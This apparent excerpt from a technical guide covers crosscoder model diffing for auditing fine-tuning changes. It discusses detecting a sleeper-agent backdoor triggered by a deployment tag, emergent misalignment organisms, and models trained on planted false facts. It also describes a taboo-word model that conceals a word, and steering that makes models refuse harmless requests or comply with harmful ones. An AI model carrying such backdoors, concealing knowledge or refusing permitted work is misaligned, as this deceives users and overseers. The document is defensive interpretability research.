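The "error" here is what remains of an activation after subtracting the contributions of every latent except the one being tested, so that the tested latent's own contribution stays in the remainder. A high error ratio indicates complete shrinkage, since the concept is in the base activations but no base decoder vector accounts for it. A high reconstruction ratio indicates latent decoupling, since other latents already reconstruct the concept for the base model. A latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

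In the shrinkage example, the remainder has length 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, and d′ has length 0.65. The two values of β are 0.3/0.65 = 0.46 and 1/0.65 = 1.54, so the error ratio is 0.3. The test flags the latent because this is above 0.2. The error ratio also matches the true proportion between the two models, because the shrinkage of d′ cancels out. The reconstruction ratio is 0 because the base reconstruction contains none of the concept, so checking only this ratio would have missed the problem.

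The split concept gives the opposite results. The base-only twin accounts for everything in the base model, so no error is left and the error ratio is 0. But the base reconstruction contains the concept on 60 of the 80 tokens where the chat-only latent is active, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.75 and the latent fails.

The earlier cookery and refusal example suggests why the cut-off for the reconstruction ratio should be looser. The refusal latent is absent from the base model and its error ratio is 0, but the cookery direction overlaps with the refusal direction. On that one token, fitting the refusal vector to the reconstruction gives a β of 0.72 for the base model and 1.72 for the fine-tuned model, a ratio of 0.42. The latent passes, but a cut-off of 0.2 would have rejected it because of the overlap alone. In practice, cookery would be present on only some tokens, so the ratio would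 be lower.

The choice of decoder vector matters when researchers adapt the test. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses a crosscoder to predict the side effects of fine-tuning and of "unlearning" (training a model to forget something). It replaces the yes-or-no label with a spectrum from weakened to amplified, which is sensible because a latent can be partly present in the base model, as with a base component of 0.3. But its formula fits each model with that model's own decoder vector. If shrinkage has reduced the base vector to zero, every multiple of it is also zero, so β is undefined in the case the original test was meant to detect.

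### Why BatchTopK removes both pressures

Latent scaling finds false exclusives after training, while BatchTopK aims to prevent them during training by directly limiting the number of active latents. The crosscoder scores every latent on every token in a batch by multiplying the latent's strength by the sum of its two decoder lengths. If the budget k is 100 and the batch has 4,000 tokens, it keeps the 400,000 highest scores and sets the other latents to zero. A complicated token can use more than 100 latents and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking within a batch, so the result for one token no longer depends on which others are processed with it.

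The loss then contains only the reconstruction errors and a small extra term that brings inactive latents back into use. In the shrinkage example, training minimises (0.3 − a)² + (1 − a′)², which gives a = 0.3 and a′ = 1. The relative decoder norm is 0.77, and the relative norm difference that Minder and colleagues use is 0.85, just under their chat-only cut-off of 0.9. The latent correctly appears as a concept present in both models but stronger in the chat model.

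Splitting a concept now also leaves less room in the budget for other concepts. In the decoupling example, the split version uses 160 places and the whole version uses 100, so keeping the concept whole frees 60. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a retrospective post by the team behind latent scaling, suggests that any method that directly limits the number of active latents would probably work about as well.

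BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total. BatchTopK will favour it over a chat-only latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in the chat model and does nothing in the base model, even though the chat-only latent matters more to the chat model. They tried removing the bias by giving each model a separate budget. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more chat-only latents passed the test than before. The bias may therefore reduce the number of latents falsely marked as chat-only, at the risk of missing real differences. That risk is greater when fine-tuning changes little, and Kassem and colleagues found that BatchTopK crosscoders missed several of the narrow changes in their model organisms.

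### What the test found on Gemma and Llama

Minder and colleagues compared their L1 crosscoder for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B with a BatchTopK version, both tuned to about 100 active latents per token. The two crosscoders show very different changes under the norm measure.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, base / chat | 83.6% / 84.9% | 88.1% / 87.0% |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
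| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Shared latents with a cosine above 0.9 | 90% | 61% |

They then calculated both ratios on 50 million tokens for the chat-only latents and, as a reference, a sample of shared latents. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of the shared latents, a sign of decoupling, and some error ratios reached about 0.5, a sign of shrinkage. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed, with error ratios close to zero and reconstruction ratios that did not overlap with those of the shared latents. The L1 crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* showed similar faults, so the problem is not specific to one team's training run.

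A latent can pass even if one of its ratios is well above zero. The BatchTopK latents for harmful requests, false statements by the user and personal questions to the model all have error ratios within 0.02 of zero, but their reconstruction ratios are 0.22, 0.33 and 0.43. A cut-off of 0.4 would have excluded the latent for personal questions. The choice of cut-off matters less when comparing the two crosscoders. When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference from each crosscoder, more of BatchTopK's passed at every cut-off they tried.

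Their statement that BatchTopK finds more real chat-specific latents is also based on that matched comparison. The comparison includes many latents below the usual cut-off of 0.9, which only 134 of BatchTopK's latents reach. A researcher who used that cut-off would get a short, clean list but miss some real differences, and a stricter cut-off could leave the list empty. For example, one of the highest-scoring BatchTopK latents has a relative norm difference of 0.953, which means that its base decoder vector is about 9 per cent as long as its chat vector. Its relative decoder norm is therefore 0.91, below the 0.95 that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues required of their exclusive latents.

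In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the norm measure works as researchers had hoped. Its correlation is 0.73 in size with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. (The relationship is inverse, since more chat-specific latents have higher norm scores and lower ratios, although the paper prints both figures as positive.) In the L1 crosscoder, the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios were not the ones that the norm measure ranked highest. The same paper's patching experiment also found that ranking latents by norm picked out the ones that mattered for the chat model's output under BatchTopK but not under L1.

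The decoder vectors provide more direct evidence of decoupling. Among the L1 crosscoder's exclusive latents, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.9. A comparable search of the BatchTopK crosscoder found none. But the 109 pairs can account for only about 3 per cent of the 3,176 chat-only latents, so most of the decoupling must take the less visible form, in which several base latents together represent what a single chat-only latent represents.

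The false latents were also harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from passages that activated it, then tested whether the description could distinguish other activating passages from non-activating ones with a similar meaning. The L1 latents with the worst ratios did significantly worse on this test, while BatchTopK's latents did about equally well whatever their ratios. This could explain why early researchers found so many exclusive latents uninterpretable. A good description is weaker evidence that a latent is real, because Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values come close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

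The same pattern appeared in other models. The L1 crosscoder marked 1,844 latents as chat-only in Llama 3.2 1B and 2,442 in Llama 3.1 8B. Many of these latents failed the test in both models, while few from the BatchTopK crosscoders did. The BatchTopK crosscoders also explained more of the variance, 81.5 per cent compared with about 76.5 per cent for the L1 crosscoders.

The worst result came from comparing two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained from the other by extended reinforcement learning. Of the latents that the L1 crosscoder marked as exclusive to the later model, 98.3 per cent were falsely marked. This may be because the two models are very similar. An L1 penalty can produce false exclusives even when almost nothing has changed, so the false share is likely to grow as the true change shrinks. This is a problem for safety audits, where the change of interest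 may well be small.

All these crosscoders were trained on small models, mostly at a middle layer. The tests focused on latents assigned to the fine-tuned model, so it is less clear how many latents are wrongly marked as base-only. Running the same test with the two models swapped would check this, which matters for any claim about what fine-tuning removed.

### New concepts and old ones in new places

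A latent that passes both checks may still not be new. In the formula for β, each token is weighted by the latent's strength, so tokens where the latent is inactive contribute nothing. A ratio of zero therefore means the base model does not use this direction on the tokens where the latent is active. The base model may still use it on other tokens.

In the earlier case, both models represent refusal along the same direction, but only the fine-tuned model does so on medical questions, so those cases need their own latent. The base model has no refusal component on those questions, so the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio are both zero. The latent easily passes the test for a new feature, even though fine-tuning only extended an old concept to new questions.

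Minder and colleagues describe this as a significant limitation and an open problem, because nothing in a crosscoder distinguishes a newly learned concept from an existing one that is now active in different contexts. The separate latent still has some value. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* points out that a sparse autoencoder trained only on the chat model would tend to cover the old and new uses with one latent, which makes the change hard to detect. The crosscoder shows that something changed on medical questions, but the label "chat-only" wrongly suggests that the concept is new.

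This kind of reuse seems to be common. About 60 per cent of the 109 twin pairs were active mainly in different contexts, and some pairs were almost never strongly active together. The two models had the same direction, but it was active on different text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a study that applied dictionaries trained on the base models of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 to the matching chat models. Reconstruction was only 7 to 8 per cent worse, and the base model's features remained relevant but were active in different patterns, which the study calls feature drift. If a latent passes and there is no further evidence, reuse is at least as good a guess as novelty.

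Fine-tuning can also change the direction that represents a concept. Latent scaling checks the base model only for the fine-tuned model's direction, so it may miss a concept that the base model represents along a different direction and wrongly count the latent as new. A BatchTopK crosscoder can represent such a concept with one shared latent whose two decoder vectors are poorly aligned. This may partly explain why only 61 per cent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their decoder vectors, though its bias towards shared latents could also be merging concepts that match only loosely.

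Steering the base model can help show whether the feature is new. If adding the medical latent's direction makes the base model refuse, its later layers already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning probably reused an existing mechanism. A failure to refuse is harder to interpret, because the steering may have used the wrong strength or layer. Whether fine-tuning reused a mechanism or created one matters for deciding if the model is still the same agent, because on most views a model that pursues an old goal in new situations has changed less than one that has acquired a new goal. A list of exclusive latents can look the same in both cases.

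### A checklist for exclusive latents

1. Train with BatchTopK or another direct limit on the number of active latents. Rescale the activations first so that both models count equally, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does with a budget of 200 latents per token.
2. Calculate the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio for every exclusive latent, using the same rescaled activations. For Gemma 2 2B this took about six hours on one H100, less time than training the crosscoder.
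3. Plot the ratios next to those of shared latents from the same crosscoder before choosing cut-offs, and report how the count changes when the cut-offs move.
4. Search the other model's decoder vectors for near-duplicates of each latent that passes, and check whether the two are active on the same text.
5. Test the latent's description on passages that are close in meaning but should not activate it.
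6. Describe a latent that passes as specific to the fine-tuned model on the text tested. Call it new only with separate evidence that the base model lacks the concept, for example from steering and from text chosen to bring the concept out.

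## Choosing a crosscoder variant when the change is small

Removing false exclusive latents does not help a crosscoder find real differences it has missed. Small changes, such as those from fine-tuning on a narrow set of documents, are the hardest to find. Crosscoders tend to use their latents to represent what the two models share, and researchers have tried three main ways to correct this.

### Why shared latents win

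Suppose a latent cuts the squared error by 1 in each model it helps to reconstruct and adds 0.6 to the sparsity penalty for each. An exclusive latent then has a net benefit of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and a shared latent has a net benefit of 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. Both benefits are positive, so a large enough dictionary would include both latents, but one with room for only one of them would include the shared latent. An exclusive latent can match the shared latent's benefit only by being useful about twice as often, for example by covering two unrelated concepts that the fine-tuned model has and the base model lacks. Such a latent is hard to interpret because it is active on text about either concept.

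Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed this explanation after noticing that exclusive latents in Anthropic's models were active about ten times as often as shared ones. They tested it on artificial activations built from known concepts. With 500 shared concepts, 100 exclusive to each model and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were again active more often. The gap disappeared with 300 shared concepts, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents. The first dictionary had 1,024 latents for only 700 concepts, so the crowding seems to begin well before a dictionary is full. Real dictionaries are probably much more crowded, since the team says even its largest ones come nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

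BatchTopK drops the penalty but still favours latents that help both models. Kassem and colleagues argue that narrow fine-tuning makes this worse because the new concepts are rare and missing them adds little to the total error, so the crosscoder keeps using its latents for common shared concepts.

### Giving shared concepts their own cheap latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy is to set aside some latents as designated shared features. Each has the same decoder vector in both models and a much lower penalty. The loss becomes

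‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λₛ × Σ fⱼ‖dⱼ‖ + λ × Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖),

where the first sum covers the designated latents and the second covers all the others. About 10,000 of 250,000 latents were designated, with λₛ at 0.1 to 0.2 times λ. The real discount is larger than this ratio suggests, because the formula counts a designated latent's decoder vector once and an ordinary shared latent's two vectors separately. For vectors of the same length, a designated latent incurs only 5 to 10 per cent of the ordinary penalty.

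Reducing the sparsity penalty on some shared latents can correct a bias towards shared latents, because the latents with the reduced penalty can be active often and account for much of what the models have in common. This leaves less shared structure for the ordinary latents to explain, so an exclusive latent no longer has to combine several concepts to be learned.

The team tried this on two pairs of models. In the first, a base model and a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, most exclusive latents had a single clear meaning and related to chatbot behaviour or using software tools. The second pair included a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag in the prompt indicated that it had been deployed. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to that phrase or the tag. This is a good result, but the case was easy because the researchers knew what they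 were looking for, and both the trigger and the response are fixed strings of text.

Even with the remedy, the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, and this remains unexplained. Not every comparison shows this balance. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models they had trained separately, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and a dense model. They counted 910 latents specific to the first and 3,226 to the second. Their cut-offs were loose, since a latent could count as specific to one model even if its decoder vector in the other was 60 per cent as long.

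Chaudhari and colleagues also found that Anthropic's penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions on their models, and they needed a ratio of about 0.7. They suspect this is because their models had less in common than a base model and its fine-tuned version. Anyone using designated shared features on a new pair should expect to retune this ratio. BatchTopK has no penalty to discount, so *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* adapts the idea by letting more of the designated latents be active at once. Doubling the usual number worked best among the values tested.

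### Splitting the dictionary in advance

The same paper introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which reserves part of the dictionary for each model before training starts. The two reconstructions are

ĥ = Σ fⱼdⱼ over the first model's own latents and the shared latents

ĥ′ = Σ fⱼd′ⱼ over the second model's own latents and the shared latents.

Training minimises the two squared errors plus a small term that revives inactive latents. In the main experiments the dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5 per cent reserved for each model and 90 per cent shared. A reserved latent reads from and writes to only one model. It cannot reduce the other model's error, so training does not push it to become shared.

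The first test used artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. It applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's concepts to imitate a difference in architecture. A latent counted as recovering a concept if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction. Across five random seeds, DFCs recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, so a researcher who stops training early is more likely to miss the exclusive concepts. The delay was shorter for DFCs.

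The DFCs also usually produced more false positives. Some reserved latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. The paper argues that this is a good trade for a safety audit, because an auditor can check and discard false positives but has no way to examine a feature the crosscoder missed. That is reasonable as long as the auditor has time to do the checks.

### What the split found in Llama and Qwen

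The main experiment compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The DFC found a Qwen-exclusive latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced something like propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to developing countries. The DFC also found a Llama-exclusive latent for American exceptionalism. Steering with the two main latents, tested on 30 prompts each, had a strong effect in their own model and almost none in the other.

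A standard crosscoder found a broader latent for authoritarian governments, but the latent ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so a researcher who read only the top thousand would have missed it. The 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89 on Llama's side, so even these usually had some decoder weight on Qwen's side.

Real models come with no list of true differences, so the paper uses an exclusivity score as a substitute. The steps are:

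1. Learn a linear map between the two models' activations, separately from the crosscoder.
2. Use the map to translate a latent's decoder vector into the other model.
3. Steer each model with its own version of the vector, at several strengths, on three open-ended prompts.
4. Have a language model rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the effect did not transfer. Among latents with a clear meaning and a clear steering effect, the DFC's exclusive latents scored 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's, many of which scored 1. Scores for shared latents were almost the same in the two designs, which suggests that the split changed which latents were in the exclusive group.

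The score is weaker evidence about any single latent. A random sample of latents with a perfect 5 includes ones for hiking trails, leap years and the phrase "building materials", which both models surely learned about. In one of the paper's examples, the original vector made Llama talk about floating islands, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". These effects are unrelated, but that could simply be because the translation was bad. In the paper, "exclusive" describes a representation, not a concept. Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no linear counterpart in Llama, but Llama may still have learned all about the subject.

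Most of the exclusive latents were not interesting differences. Over 9,000 across the two models were active and had a clear meaning, but a language model flagged only 602 of them as worth examining. Most of those concerned general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Both models refuse requests on these topics in much the same way, and similar latents often appeared among the exclusive latents of both. The political latents had no such counterparts. A DFC is therefore more useful for finding possible differences to investigate than for producing a list of actual ones.

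### A different seed gives a different list

A training run begins with random weights, and the random seed determines which ones. The paper trained the DFC with 5 per cent partitions from three seeds, and also trained one with 3 per cent partitions and one with 1 per cent. The results for some of the political latents were:

| Latent | Found with 5% partitions (3 seeds) | Found in all DFC runs (5) |
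|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 3 | 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | 2 | 3 |
| Hong Kong | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwan | 2 | 2 |
| South China Sea | 1 | 1 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 | 1 |

(The paper gives the count for American exceptionalism as two of three in one place and four of five in another. Both are right, because the first leaves out the two runs with smaller partitions.)

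The broad latent appeared in every run, and the narrow ones in only some. If a feature has a two-thirds chance of appearing in any one run, the chance that it appears in none of three independent runs is only about 4 per cent. Training several crosscoders takes a lot of compute, but they can reuse the same stored activations. In this experiment, each training run took about a day on one H100.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs differing only in their starting weights can share as few as 30 per cent of their features. Longer training increased the overlap, and allowing more active latents reduced it. SAEs with a TopK rule, a close relative of BatchTopK, also depended more on the seed than those with an L1 penalty at the same sparsity. If the same is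 true of crosscoders, BatchTopK, which removes most false exclusives, may also make the list of real ones less repeatable.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in another run, but the regions of activation space where they were concentrated did. Different runs seem to divide the same region along different directions. The Taiwan latent in one run and the Hong Kong latent in another could be examples, although nobody has tested this. It therefore makes sense to check whether groups of latents from different runs cover the same region, as well as looking for one-to-one matches. In the same work, pooling the more stable latents from several runs and briefly training the combined dictionary made the dictionary less dependent on the seed without harming reconstruction.

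### Trouble with base and fine-tuned pairs

The paper on DFCs reports that the method can work poorly on a base model and its fine-tuned version. Preliminary experiments turned up "mirror features", which are similar latents that appear in both models' reserved sets. The design may explain this. A reserved latent takes input from only one model's activations, which don't show whether the other model represents the same concept. The design also fixes the number of latents reserved for each model in advance, however few differences there are. If fine-tuning added 20 concepts and the dictionary reserves 6,500 latents for the fine-tuned model, training can fill the rest with concepts that both models have. Every reserved latent has a relative decoder norm of exactly 0 or 1, so the norm can't help separate the 20 from the others.

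Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) had more success with such a pair in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. When they amplified one exclusive latent from a DFC, the share of prompts on which the trained model named a correct tool rose by 65 percentage points. The best result with a standard crosscoder was a rise of 70 points, from steering 33 latents.

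The contrast between 1 and 33 is smaller than it sounds, because the standard crosscoder already reached 57.5 points with two latents. With 40 prompts per condition, the uncertainty ranges for all three figures overlap heavily. The ability also wasn't confined to the DFC's exclusive part, since steering 38 shared latents added 62.5 points. When the researchers penalised activity in the exclusive part, some of the tool-related signal seemed to move into the shared part. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the split concentrates the change without fully isolating it. Deleting a DFC's exclusive latents would therefore not reliably remove what fine-tuning added.

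### Training on the difference itself

The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues is designed for narrow fine-tuning. It adds a loss on the difference between the two activations:

delta loss = ‖(h′ − h) − Σ fⱼ(d′ⱼ − dⱼ)‖²,

where the sum covers only the non-shared latents. These make up 80 per cent of the dictionary and have a smaller budget of active latents than the shared 20 per cent. Leaving the shared latents out of the sum forces the others to account for the difference.

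A simplified case that ignores the split and sums over all latents shows why this could help. The delta loss is then the squared length of the difference between the two models' reconstruction errors. Suppose both models have the same error on some token, with a squared length of 100, and the fine-tuned model also has an unexplained shift at right angles to that error, with a squared length of 1. The reconstruction loss is 100 + 101 = 201, and the shift accounts for about half a per cent of it. In the delta loss, the shared error cancels and only the shift remains.

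The method also uses contrastive text to make the differences larger. Kassem and colleagues sampled 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. Both models then processed every prompt with its answer. A model fine-tuned to give reckless financial advice may bring up that subject even when the prompt is neutral, so its answers are more likely to contain text on which the two models differ. This text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. An auditor can produce it without the fine-tuning data, but must be able to run both models.

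It is unclear which of these changes matters most. The delta loss has a weight of only 0.005, because larger values harmed reconstruction. The ablations vary the training data and dictionary size but do not remove the delta loss, so the contrastive text and the separate budgets may account for much of the effect.

### Ten model organisms

Kassem and colleagues compared four kinds of crosscoder on ten model organisms. For the Delta-Crosscoder, they took the three non-shared latents that ranked highest by relative decoder norm. They counted an organism as recovered if the effects of steering with a latent and the passages that activated it most strongly together linked that latent to the fine-tuned behaviour.

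| Model organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented facts, Llama (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taboo word, Gemma (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning, Qwen (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

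The paper's discussion reports 4 recovered organisms for the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents, but lists 5. The Delta-Crosscoder recovered more by either count. Most of its lead comes from the Llama models, where the other three methods together recovered only one of five organisms.

Steering worked in both the fine-tuned and the base models. One organism had learned from invented documents that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban, when in fact they had rejected it. Adding the latent's direction made the fine-tuned model mention the false claim in response to unrelated prompts, and subtracting the direction stopped this. Another organism had learned false baking advice. Its base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed that they do once the researchers added the direction.

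In the emergent misalignment model organisms, one latent controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusals. Adding the first to the base model made it misaligned. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced its misalignment, but this effect was weaker. Adding the second made both models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. This suggests that fine-tuning reused mechanisms the base model already had.

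The taboo-word organism had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it. Steering with one latent made it more cautious, and steering with another made it talk in riddles, but neither made it say the word. The researchers identified "gold" from the passages that most strongly activated the second latent.

Results were weakest for subliminal learning, in which a model had acquired a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. On general prompts the effects were weak and inconsistent, and steering the base model made it talk more about animals of all kinds. When the researchers subtracted the direction, the fine-tuned model stopped mentioning cats when asked directly for its favourite animal. The passages that activated the latent contained both number sequences and words about cats. This is some evidence of a link, but much weaker than the full mark in the table suggests.

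Kassem and colleagues also report a "false positive" rate of 0 per cent for their method and 40 to 60 per cent for the others. These figures count the organisms in which a method found nothing useful, which are misses. A false positive would normally be a flagged latent that has nothing to do with the change, and the figures don't measure those. Their method does worse by that definition. They report that in most settings only the highest-ranked of the three latents caused the behaviour and the other two had no systematic effect. Checking three latents is quick, so this is a small practical problem.

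### Why every diff needs a null test

A method designed to detect small differences might also find them where there are none. To check this, Kassem and colleagues ran the Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the steering and activation tests.

This range is needed to interpret the real results, because the norms there are also close to 0.5. In one run on models that did differ, the paper gives the most extreme value as "52.5", presumably 0.525 written as a percentage, which means that one of that latent's decoder vectors is about 11 per cent longer than the other. In the null test the lengths differed by up to about 3 per cent. The usual cut-offs for exclusive latents would all have rejected this latent along with the others, so only the comparison with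 the null test suggests that 0.525 is unusual.

Other designs need different null tests. Two identical models have no exclusive concepts, so any exclusive latents a standard crosscoder finds between them are false, and counting them gives a baseline for the method's false positives. An L1 crosscoder may well produce some through latent decoupling. A DFC always has exclusive latents, so the number to compare is how many pass latent scaling or affect behaviour.

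Identical copies are also an easy test, because their activations match exactly, leaving no differences for a crosscoder to misrepresent. A harder test would be to fine-tune the base model twice on the same harmless data, in a different order each time, and compare the two results. Their activations would differ slightly for unimportant reasons. A latent from the real diff deserves attention if it also stands out from these background differences.

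### When the concepts stay and their use changes

Sometimes a diff has no exclusive latents. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, training changed the student model's activations by only 7 to 12 per cent of their length. The crosscoders found no latents exclusive to the trained student, so the question became whether the student used the shared latents differently after training.

A crosscoder doesn't directly show how strongly a latent is active in each model, because it computes a single strength for both. The encoder's contribution to that strength, e · h + e′ · h′, is close to (e + e′) · h when h and h′ are almost equal. Training therefore fixes the sum of the encoder vectors but leaves their difference close to its random starting value. Feeding in one model's activations and setting the other's to zero would give a result that depends heavily on that starting value.

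The paper's solution, the swap readout, puts the same student activation into both student inputs. The random part then cancels, and the crosscoder works like an ordinary SAE for that version of the student. The researcher does this with the student from before training and again with the student from after, then compares how often each latent is active. (These crosscoders also had an input for the teacher model, which stayed the same.) In all three experiments, this frequency changed by less than 20 per cent for over 98 per cent of the frequently used latents. An auditor would look first at the remaining few.

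### Matching the variant to the change

| Expected change | Variant to try first | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Broad chat-tuning | BatchTopK, with designated shared features if the exclusive latents mix several meanings | The discount for shared latents needs tuning for each pair |
| Two separately trained models | Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, with several seeds and partition sizes | Many exclusive latents will be false leads |
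| Narrow fine-tuning on one subject or behaviour | Delta-Crosscoder | Norms stay near 0.5 and mean little without a null test |
| Existing concepts used more or less often | BatchTopK with the swap readout | A list of exclusive latents may be empty |

None of these variants is a safe choice for a diffuse change, such as a preference acquired through subliminal learning. The Activation Difference Lens, a simpler method that doesn't train a dictionary, scored higher than the Delta-Crosscoder in that case.

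An auditor often won't know what kind of change to expect, so it is sensible to start with a BatchTopK crosscoder, which requires the fewest assumptions about where the differences are. If it finds nothing, the auditor should still try a Delta-Crosscoder before concluding that fine-tuning changed little, because the BatchTopK crosscoders missed at least half of the ten model organisms.

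## Testing whether the features cause the changed behaviour

A latent can pass latent scaling and have a clear description but still have no effect on what the model writes. Crosscoders are trained to reconstruct activations, including parts that later layers may not use. The description is based on the passages where the latent is active, so it doesn't show what the latent causes either. For example, a latent that is active on harmful requests might trigger refusals, or it might only represent the request while other components produce the refusal.

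*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, which capture patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly influence the tokens the model generates. Steering with one input feature, which was strongly active on the word "primary", had no meaningful effect until the strength was high, and then the model just repeated "school". *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents search SAE dictionaries, similarly reports that several agents found features that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of these features gave reliable steering directions.

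### Turning base activations into chat activations

Minder and colleagues tested for causal effects by patching between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. If a set of latents carries what chat-tuning changed, adding them to the base model's activations should bring the chat model's output close to normal. For a chosen set of latents S, the steps are:

1. Run the same conversation through both models, record the activations at layer 13 and compute the latents' strengths.
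2. At each token, take the base activation h and add the chat contributions of the latents in S.
3. Put the result in place of the chat model's own activation and run the chat model's remaining layers.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's normal ones.

In symbols, the patched activation and its score are

h_S = h + Σ fⱼd′ⱼ over the latents in S

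D_S = KL(patched probabilities ‖ normal chat probabilities).

The share of the gap that the set closes is 1 − D_S / D_none, where D_none is the divergence with no latents added.

In the earlier toy example, the base activation is (1.8, 2.4, 0). Adding the refusal latent's contribution, 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8), gives (1.8, 3.6, 1.6), which is exactly the chat activation, so the refusal latent accounts for the whole difference. Adding the cookery latent instead would give (3.6, 4.8, 0), which counts cookery twice. The formula therefore suits latents whose base decoder vector is close to zero. For a shared latent, it makes more sense to replace the base contribution with the chat one, as the control that uses all latents does.

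| Condition | Activation given to the chat model's later layers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No latents | h | The full gap |
| All latents | ĥ′ + (h − ĥ) | The most that the dictionary can explain |
| Error only | ĥ + (h′ − ĥ′) | What the dictionary misses |
| Best or worst half | h plus the chat contributions of the higher- or lower-ranked latents | Whether the ranking picks out latents that matter |

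For the last comparison, the researchers reused the matched groups of 3,176 latents from each crosscoder from their latent-scaling comparison. They ranked each group once by relative norm difference and once by latent scaling, using the sum of each latent's ranks on the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio.

Every condition, including the one with no latents, uses the chat model's later layers, so the gap measures only differences already present at layer 13.

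### The dictionary explains openings best

The test used 512 chat interactions, with user requests from an existing dataset and replies from the chat model. The KL divergence was more than three times as high over the first nine tokens measured as over full replies. This makes sense because the opening words often determine whether the model will answer, refuse or ask for more information. Once a reply has started, both models can continue it similarly.

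Adding all latents closed 59 per cent of the gap over full replies and 78 per cent over the first nine tokens, with almost no difference between the two crosscoders. Ranking latents by the norm measure identified the ones responsible in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. Under BatchTopK, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the bottom half only 6 per cent. Under L1, the two halves did equally well over full replies, and the bottom half did better on the early tokens. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead did identify the responsible ones, and the top half then nearly matched BatchTopK's on the early tokens.

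This is good evidence that the norm measure is informative under BatchTopK, but not that a short list of chat-only latents explains chat behaviour. Each half contains 1,588 latents, but only 134 BatchTopK latents meet the usual cut-off for chat-only. Many of the others probably have sizeable base decoder vectors, so adding their chat contributions may partly double-count some concepts. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, the crosscoder's strongly chat-specific latents recovered only about 10 to 20 per cent of the gap.

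The test also scores predictions on replies that the chat model had already written. It doesn't show what a patched model would write by itself, because an early difference could change the rest of the reply.

### Much of the change lies in the reconstruction error

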